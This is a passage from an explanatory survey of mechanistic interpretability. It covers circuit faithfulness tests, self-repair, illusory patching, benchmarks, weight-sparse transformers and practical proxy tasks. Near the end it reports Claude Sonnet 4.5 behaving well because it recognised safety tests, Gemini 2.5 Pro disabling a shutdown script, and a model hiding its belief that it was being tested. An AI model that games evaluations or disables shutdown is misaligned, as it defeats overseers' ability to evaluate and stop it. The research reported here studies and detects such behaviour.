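Other choices change the score without changing the question. The indirect-object score also rose as Miller and colleagues averaged over more sentences to get the replacement values. A faithfulness of 87% therefore doesn't measure how much of the mechanism a circuit contains. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports several diagnostics together because a different ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

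### Hypothesis tests on published circuits

A score also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the three criteria into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** after the researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance on the same prompts.
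- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate how much an irrelevant connection matters, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove connections from those.

The tests covered two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. In the "greater-than" task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. In the docstring task, a model predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

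| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: fraction of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits from GPT-2 small, the only full language model in the study, failed every test. But the equivalence test is an odd standard, because a circuit that scores 0.01 logits below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 logits too high on half of the prompts and 3 too low on the rest passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers found no strong evidence against the circuit, and they did not study how often these tests miss a real difference.

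The failures on minimality are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model, so they include important parts of GPT-2 small, even though their boundaries are wrong.

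One result casts doubt on tests that remove a circuit. When the researchers replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This did not happen with zero ablation.

### When later layers compensate

Ablation may misstate how much a component contributes, because the rest of the model can respond to the ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this response in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They compared two effects of each layer on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers react.

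For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of that layer's output. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit of "Rome". If it is removed, a later attention layer adds 0.9 more and the MLP layers subtract 0.5 less. The logit falls by only 0.6, so the model has made up 70% of the loss, which is about the average McGrath and colleagues found in the middle layers.

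The researchers who found the backup heads in GPT-2 small suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla shows the same behaviour, but its developers did not use dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training sometimes breaks components even without dropout, which would make backups useful, but they had no evidence.

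Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on general text and found compensation in several model families. It was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, though it sometimes exceeded the loss. Part of it came from the final layer normalisation. If removing a head makes the residual vector smaller, the normalisation divides by a smaller number, and every other contribution to the logits grows. This can look like backup behaviour even though no other component has changed its output.

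A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Automatic methods that remove components with little total effect can discard a head that supplies the answer in the intact model. Measuring direct effects as well can catch this mistake, but only for components that write directly to the logits. Ablating several components together can also reveal backups, though researchers have to guess which ones to combine.

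### A patch that opens a dormant route

Patching can also make a component look important when it is not. The risk is greatest when researchers patch along a single direction in a component's activations instead of replacing them all. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from input $A$ into input $B$ gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + \big(v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B\big)\, v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network of three hidden units to show what can go wrong. It turns an input $x$ into $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first also equals $x$ but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero.

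Now suppose we patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from the input 5 into the input 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5. The direction therefore seems to carry the input, but the third unit is still 1. The patch changed the output by using the difference in the first unit to switch on the second, which is inactive in normal operation.

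Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads pass the name-mover heads information about whether the repeated name came first or second. An MLP layer lies between the two groups, but the original study found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues searched this layer's neurons for the direction that would best change the position information when patched. They measured how much each patch reduced the right name's score lead over the wrong name. A 100% reduction means the two names score equally on average, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher.

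| Patched activations | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP layer | −8% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

A single direction thus had a large effect even though replacing the whole layer had almost none. The layer's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity affect nothing later. Activity in those dimensions still differs between prompts, and a patch can divert these differences into a dormant direction. The main check the researchers recommend is to remove the disconnected part of the direction, and doing so eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed a similar check, keeping an effect of 127.5%.

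The same mechanism can mislead researchers who edit facts by changing a model's weights. An edit may succeed by creating a new route through a layer that never stored the fact, so its success does not show where the fact was stored.

In the three-unit network, the distinction between the real and the dormant route depends partly on the choice of axes for the hidden layer. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating these axes can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal, while the other two become a disconnected and a dormant direction. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream, so the distinction is more meaningful there, but only if one accepts the model's components as the right units.

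### More than one explanation can fit

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds in networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. They tried two strategies. The first finds a circuit and then interprets it, while the second starts with an algorithm and looks for activations that implement it. Neither gave a unique answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm matched different parts of it.

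A tiny example shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Take a network that should output 1 if exactly one of its inputs $a$ and $b$ is 1:

$$h_1 = \operatorname{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \operatorname{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

In one account, $h_1$ counts the ones, $h_2$ measures the excess over one, and the output is the count minus twice the excess. In another, $h_1$ detects "at least one", $h_2$ detects "both", and the output means "at least one but not both". Both accounts give the right output for all four inputs. If we count any output above one half as a yes, both also predict the result of copying either hidden unit's value from one input to another.

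The problem extends beyond tiny networks. Sheng and Fu cite recent work that searched a language model for different circuits for the same task and found several faithful ones with little overlap. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) suggests that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. In the model with two identical routes, for example, completeness rules out each one-route circuit and leaves only the circuit containing both routes. However, completeness is so hard to test that this helps little in practice.

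### With enough freedom, any algorithm fits

Researchers who start with an algorithm need a map between its variables and the network's activations. In the indirect-object task, one variable might be the position of the repeated name. To test the map, they change the variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both give the same answer. Makelov and colleagues used a simple map of this kind when they searched for a direction.

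In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the map can match any network to any algorithm if there is no limit on its complexity. Suppose a layer's activations are different for every input. A complex enough map can identify the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variable itself, and translate any change in the variable into activations that produce the required answer. A match is then no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. In an experiment, language models with random weights perfectly matched the algorithm for the indirect-object task, even though they can't do the task.

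Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. A match is then informative, since a linear map can't do the whole computation. But a linear search may miss a real mechanism if the network represents a relevant variable nonlinearly, such as along a curve. The linear representation hypothesis therefore matters for testing circuits as well as for interpreting features, because without it or some other limit on the map, matching an algorithm to a network is no evidence that the network uses that algorithm. Restricting the map to be linear is still not enough, as the dormant route in GPT-2's MLP layer shows.

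### How stable are the circuits researchers extract?

If the evidence does not determine a unique circuit, small changes in a study might produce a different one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate with a margin of error. They tested EAP-IG, a widely used method that scores connections with gradients averaged between a normal and an altered prompt. When they resampled the inputs, paraphrased the prompts, changed the method's settings and added noise, the circuits varied considerably. They recommend routinely reporting this variation. Seth and colleagues, by contrast, describe circuits from EAP-IG and related methods as highly stable when the data change.

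The size of the units may explain part of the disagreement. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP-IG and a second attribution method, RelP, to extract circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, from five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of these example circuits.

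They asked whether circuits were consistent, so that examples of one task used the same units, and specific, so that removing a task's circuit hurt that task more than removing another task's circuit did. They measured specificity as the difference between these two drops in accuracy:

| Units and method | Share of an example's circuit found in the task's circuit (median) | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
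|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but inconsistent, and autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in a preliminary test on one model. Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent but hardly specific, so removing one can ruin a task just because every task needs those components. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers.

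Neither result shows that the circuits are wrong, since different tasks may share machinery and two science questions about different facts have little reason to use the same neurons. It is more worrying that, for circuits of heads and MLP layers, changing the method made more difference than changing the task. Li and Subramani measured overlap by dividing the number of units that two circuits share by the number in at least one of them. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

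In Sheng and Fu's proof-predicting transformers, the overlap between two models' ten highest-scoring attention heads depended heavily on how the software broke ties. One model was ordinary, and the other had 75% of its weights set to zero. The overlap was 0.67 when the software broke ties by the heads' order in the model, but only 0.03 when it broke them at random. A separate scoring method without ties gave 0.006, about what chance would produce.

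Some of their conclusions held when the researchers changed how they extracted the circuits. For example, the relative sizes of circuits from differently trained models stayed the same whether a head's queries and keys were treated as one unit or two. The researchers also removed the components that a model used for proofs combining several rules but not for the corresponding single-rule proofs. In the model with 75% of its weights set to zero, this reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. This supports a claim about what those components do, even if the circuit is not unique.

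### Can several descriptions be valid?

Some researchers reply that an explanation need not be unique. Sheng and Fu cite work on causal abstraction, the theory behind matching algorithms to networks, which shows that one network can have several valid descriptions at different levels. For example, a program's source code and its compiled machine instructions both correctly describe what a computer does. In the small network above, "at least one but not both" is a coarser version of the counting account, so the two are compatible. Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network.

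This reply works when the descriptions are compatible. It doesn't help when a head is necessary under one description but not under another, or when two algorithms predict different answers after the same intervention. Researchers can then look for an experiment where the explanations predict different results. In the counting network, the value of $y$ after a swap can distinguish the two accounts, even though the yes-or-no answer can't. Copying $h_1$ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0) gives an output of 2. The counting account predicts this value, while the logical account predicts only a yes.

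Two explanations that predict the same results for every experiment so far may still make different predictions for untested inputs. This may not matter to someone who only wants to edit a model's answers on familiar prompts, but it matters for Olah's goal of judging safety in unfamiliar situations.

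## What can stand in for ground truth?

Several explanations can fit the same evidence, so researchers would like to test their methods on models whose mechanism they already know. They can build such models by writing a program into a transformer's weights or by training a transformer to follow one. They can also train models that are easier to interpret, or judge an explanation by whether it is useful instead of whether it matches the true mechanism.

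### Programs compiled into weights

Tracr (2023) compiles short programs into transformers that run them. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP layers can do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the transformer, an early MLP layer marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks so far. On "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5.

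The program fixes the role of every component, so researchers can check a method's answer directly. A method that returns a circuit without the averaging head is wrong. In some cases, though, the right circuit depends on the kind of ablation, as Miller and colleagues found for one such program.

Compiled models are very different from trained ones. Khan and colleagues call the compiled weights unrealistic, and the compiler gives each variable its own dimensions, so there is no superposition. A method can therefore succeed on Tracr models because they lack the difficulties that make language models hard to interpret. A failure is more informative, though a method that would work elsewhere could also fail because of the unrealistic weights.

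Models with a known mechanism are most useful for showing that a method can fail. For example, the toy model in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* exposed the transcoders' shortcuts, but it can't show how often such shortcuts occur in Claude or Llama.

### Models trained to contain a circuit

InterpBench is a collection of more realistic models, each trained to use the same circuit as the Tracr version of a program. In the fraction program, for example, replacing the marks for "x a a" (1, 0, 0) with those for "x x a" (1, 1, 0) changes the final answer from 1/3 to 2/3. Training adjusts the new model until swapping the output of the corresponding MLP layer has the same effect. It also penalises any effect from components outside the circuit, so swapping their outputs should leave the answer at 1/3.

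According to Khan and colleagues, the resulting weights and activations are close to those of naturally trained transformers. The mechanisms are less natural because the penalty discourages backup components, which complicate the study of GPT-2 and Chinchilla, and because each model performs a single small task, such as counting or sorting. The circuits in the 84 InterpBench models that Khan and colleagues used have 1.9 components on average and at most ten, while the indirect-object circuit has 26.

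Most benchmarks of this kind test whether a method finds the right components. In June 2026, Khan and colleagues released one that tests whether a language model can explain them. They give an AI agent the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. The agent inspects each component, proposes a function for it, and writes code to test the proposal by intervening on the model. It then describes the component, assigns it one of five role labels, and says what task the whole circuit performs. The researchers wrote the reference answers from the original programs.

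| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct descriptions of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Scores on the role labels overstate the agents' ability. An agent that gave every component the most common label would be right 44% of the time, and Qwen labelled two thirds of the components correctly but described them poorly. Each description received the lower of two language models' grades. The stronger agents usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but then failed to test them properly because their plans were incomplete or their code was broken.

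Khan and colleagues also tried the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude explained eight of the ten components correctly. GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. This is encouraging, but there is no program to check these answers against. The agents may also have remembered parts of an analysis of the circuit that another group published in 2025. Khan and colleagues had left the indirect-object task out of their benchmark because of the same risk.

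### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers know the correct circuits in InterpBench's models, so they can use those models to test the scores they judge circuits by. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) tests one such score, faithfulness. It uses the known circuits of ten InterpBench models and four published circuits from pretrained language models. It makes altered copies of each circuit by replacing some components with the same number from outside the circuit, so all the circuits in a comparison are the same size.

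For each pair, they checked which circuit had the higher faithfulness, measured by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. On a separate set of prompts, they checked which circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better, usually by counting how often it gave the same answer. This second test always used resample ablation, while the ablation behind the faithfulness score varied. The table shows how often faithfulness preferred the altered copy with the worse behaviour:

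| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Ten InterpBench tasks | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

When the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness under resample ablation, it was usually only slightly worse. On the greater-than task, the average difference in these cases was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 25.5 points under zero ablation. Comparisons with the known circuits could be even more misleading. In one InterpBench model under zero ablation, the worse circuit scored higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered copy, and it was worse by 61 points on average.

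The problem also affects circuits found automatically. Among circuits from four common methods on the language-model tasks, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, even with resample ablation. A better search method can't solve this if the better circuit then scores lower.

The paper attributes much of the problem to what it calls context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. A circuit may then score well because it works with the replacement values, even if it describes the normal computation poorly. To test this, the researchers selected 100 cases in which faithfulness persistently scored the worse circuit higher, and restored some of the original signals. The ranking reversed in 96 of them. This is strong evidence that context distortion contributes to such cases, but because the cases were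 selected, we can't tell from them how much of the overall problem it explains.

Some disagreements have a simpler cause, which is that matching the model's probabilities and matching its answers are different goals. Suppose the full model gives "Anna" a probability of 0.55 and "Tom" 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The first circuit has the wrong answer, but its probabilities are much closer to the model's, with a KL divergence of 0.007 against 0.69. It isn't obvious that the second circuit is a better account of the model. The paper acknowledges this difference, but near ties like this one can't easily explain large losses in accuracy.

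A circuit could also pass the behavioural test by giving all the right answers through the wrong mechanism. There is still some reason to trust the test in these models, because the known InterpBench circuits matched at least 97.3% of the full model's answers, and altered copies generally did worse as the researchers replaced more components.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) compares methods largely on naturally trained models, so success on it is more relevant to language models than success on Tracr programs. But nobody knows the right circuits in those models, and Khan and colleagues report that the benchmark scores circuits by two measures derived from faithfulness. If the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness, so can the worse of two methods. The benchmark can therefore show which methods find circuits that reproduce behaviour under its chosen ablation,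 but not necessarily which ones find the mechanism.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

To make the true mechanism easier to see, OpenAI's researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, November 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels (single coordinates) of the residual stream, so the model is less able to spread a concept over many channels.

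The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer, when everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average over the training data. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall loss.

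The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and nine connections. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

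The circuit is detailed enough to follow weight by weight and is fairly separate from the rest of the model. The two neurons and the head's relevant channels have 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses nine of them.

In another task, the model has to close a list with "]" or, if the list is inside another list, with "]]". One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This suggests that the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. For example, a flat list with one open bracket among ten tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two among ten has an average of 0.2, but a nested list with two among 40 has an average of only 0.05.

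The full model did make this mistake on long lists. The researchers also fooled it into closing a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched open bracket in a comment before the list. Both are good tests of the explanation because it predicted specific failures on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. The researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable language models.

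More complicated tasks also gave less tidy circuits, in which several nodes shared a concept and also had other functions. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues that setting weights to zero is a straightforward way to rule out interference weights. That removes one obstacle to interpreting a model, but each remaining weight may still serve several purposes. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* argues, more ambitiously, that people can understand individual weights across all the training data, rather than on one task at a time.

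### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Nobody knows a sparse model's mechanism beforehand, so a clear circuit found in one is not ground truth in the way that a compiled program is. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori) replicates the main OpenAI results but presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect the sparse models' true computations.

The search procedure allows this. It looks for a small set of nodes that does the task when all other nodes are frozen at their average values, but it does not require the selected nodes to behave as they do in the full model. Suppose a head normally attends to one token, but attends equally to all of them once the search has removed one of its inputs. If the circuit still gives the right answer, the search can keep it, even though the mechanism has changed. The OpenAI researchers consider their ablation test imperfect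 and think that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. Their account of bracket counting has support beyond the ablation test, because its prediction about long lists held in the intact model.

They also tried to link sparse models to dense ones by training a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model before every attention and MLP layer. Training also required mixed runs, which switch from one model to the other partway through, to give nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

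In one test, the dense model read a string that began with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

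The bridges can therefore find directions that influence a dense model in an expected way, but this is far from showing that the dense model uses the same circuit. Training explicitly made the two models' activations translatable, and the changes may have acted through a dormant route like the one Makelov and colleagues found. The dense model in these tests also had only four layers. The researchers call the results preliminary and suggest using bridges to study a narrow but important behaviour in a large model, such as deception.

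### Usefulness on practical tasks

Another way to judge an interpretability method is to use it on a task and compare it with the alternatives. This test works on language models of any size and does not require knowing the mechanism. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this approach after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 working on.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had mainly measured how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations with a given number of features. They could lower the reconstruction error, but didn't know how much error was acceptable or what lowering it would let them do. They learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than other classifiers because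 people could interpret it, but this prediction was mostly wrong. Autoencoders also worked poorly for making models forget information.

These results count against autoencoders as general-purpose tools, but their implications for the theory behind autoencoders are less clear. The prediction about classifiers assumed that autoencoders find the features a model uses and that interpretable features generalise better, and either assumption could be wrong. Nanda and colleagues still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as features that represent whether a model knows about a person or place. But they reduced this work because the benefits did not justify the field's level of investment.

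They now recommend choosing a measurable "proxy task" that stands for a larger goal and trying the simplest methods first. One of their examples comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

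Sometimes the simplest method is to study the model's outputs without looking inside it. Researchers at Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Judging by its written reasoning, the model seemed confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

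Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026). The team had mainly pursued a complete understanding of neural networks by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. In the year before the update, it shifted towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in its text and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

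Lindsey's reasons include several recent incidents that required investigation and a concern that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. These reasons are about urgency and are not evidence against the framework or the superposition theory, since a laboratory can set aside a correct theory because it is too slow to help.

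### Useful tools and correct theories

A method can also work for reasons that have little to do with the theory behind it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity from language models. The methods worked by the usual measure, which is that the model gets fewer questions right, but most of them appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Anyone who relied on the test scores alone would misunderstand what had happened inside the model and might not expect the knowledge to return.

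The same study found that individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. These results make neurons a practical choice, but they don't show that a neuron responds only to harmful text. A neuron that also responded to recipes could still do well if the test contained no recipes.

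Natural language autoencoders show even more clearly that a method can be useful without any guarantee that it is correct. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward true descriptions. The descriptions still helped reveal cases, in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, which is sensible because a false description could in principle still contain enough information to reconstruct the activation.

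Practical tasks can include a kind of ground truth. Nanda and colleagues describe an exercise in which one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and another group tried to find it. The first group knew the goal, so they could check the second group's answer. But a correct answer shows only that the second group identified the goal, which they could do without knowing which heads or neurons implemented it.

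Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test made up of such cases and still miss real deception. They also accept that important discoveries may come from open-ended research, though their own team disagrees about how much of it the field should do. A commenter on their post argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that demanding a route to practical benefits within ten years would discourage such work.

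In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, gives a different reason to aim for full understanding. Gao argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. Someone who knows only that it worked on today's models has little basis for trusting it on very different ones. This is a reason to value a correct theory before it has any application, but it doesn't help establish which theory is correct.

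Gao proposes stricter tests of the explanations themselves. Researchers could replace a feature's real activations with those predicted from a written description and check that the model still works, or they could test a circuit with causal scrubbing. Gao wrote that every existing method then scored exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone could devise, so researchers had to use weaker ones. One reader replied that full understanding is out of reach because a hidden structure anywhere in a model could invalidate an explanation. The reader added that backup heads and heads that work against the right answer make even partial explanations hard to trust.
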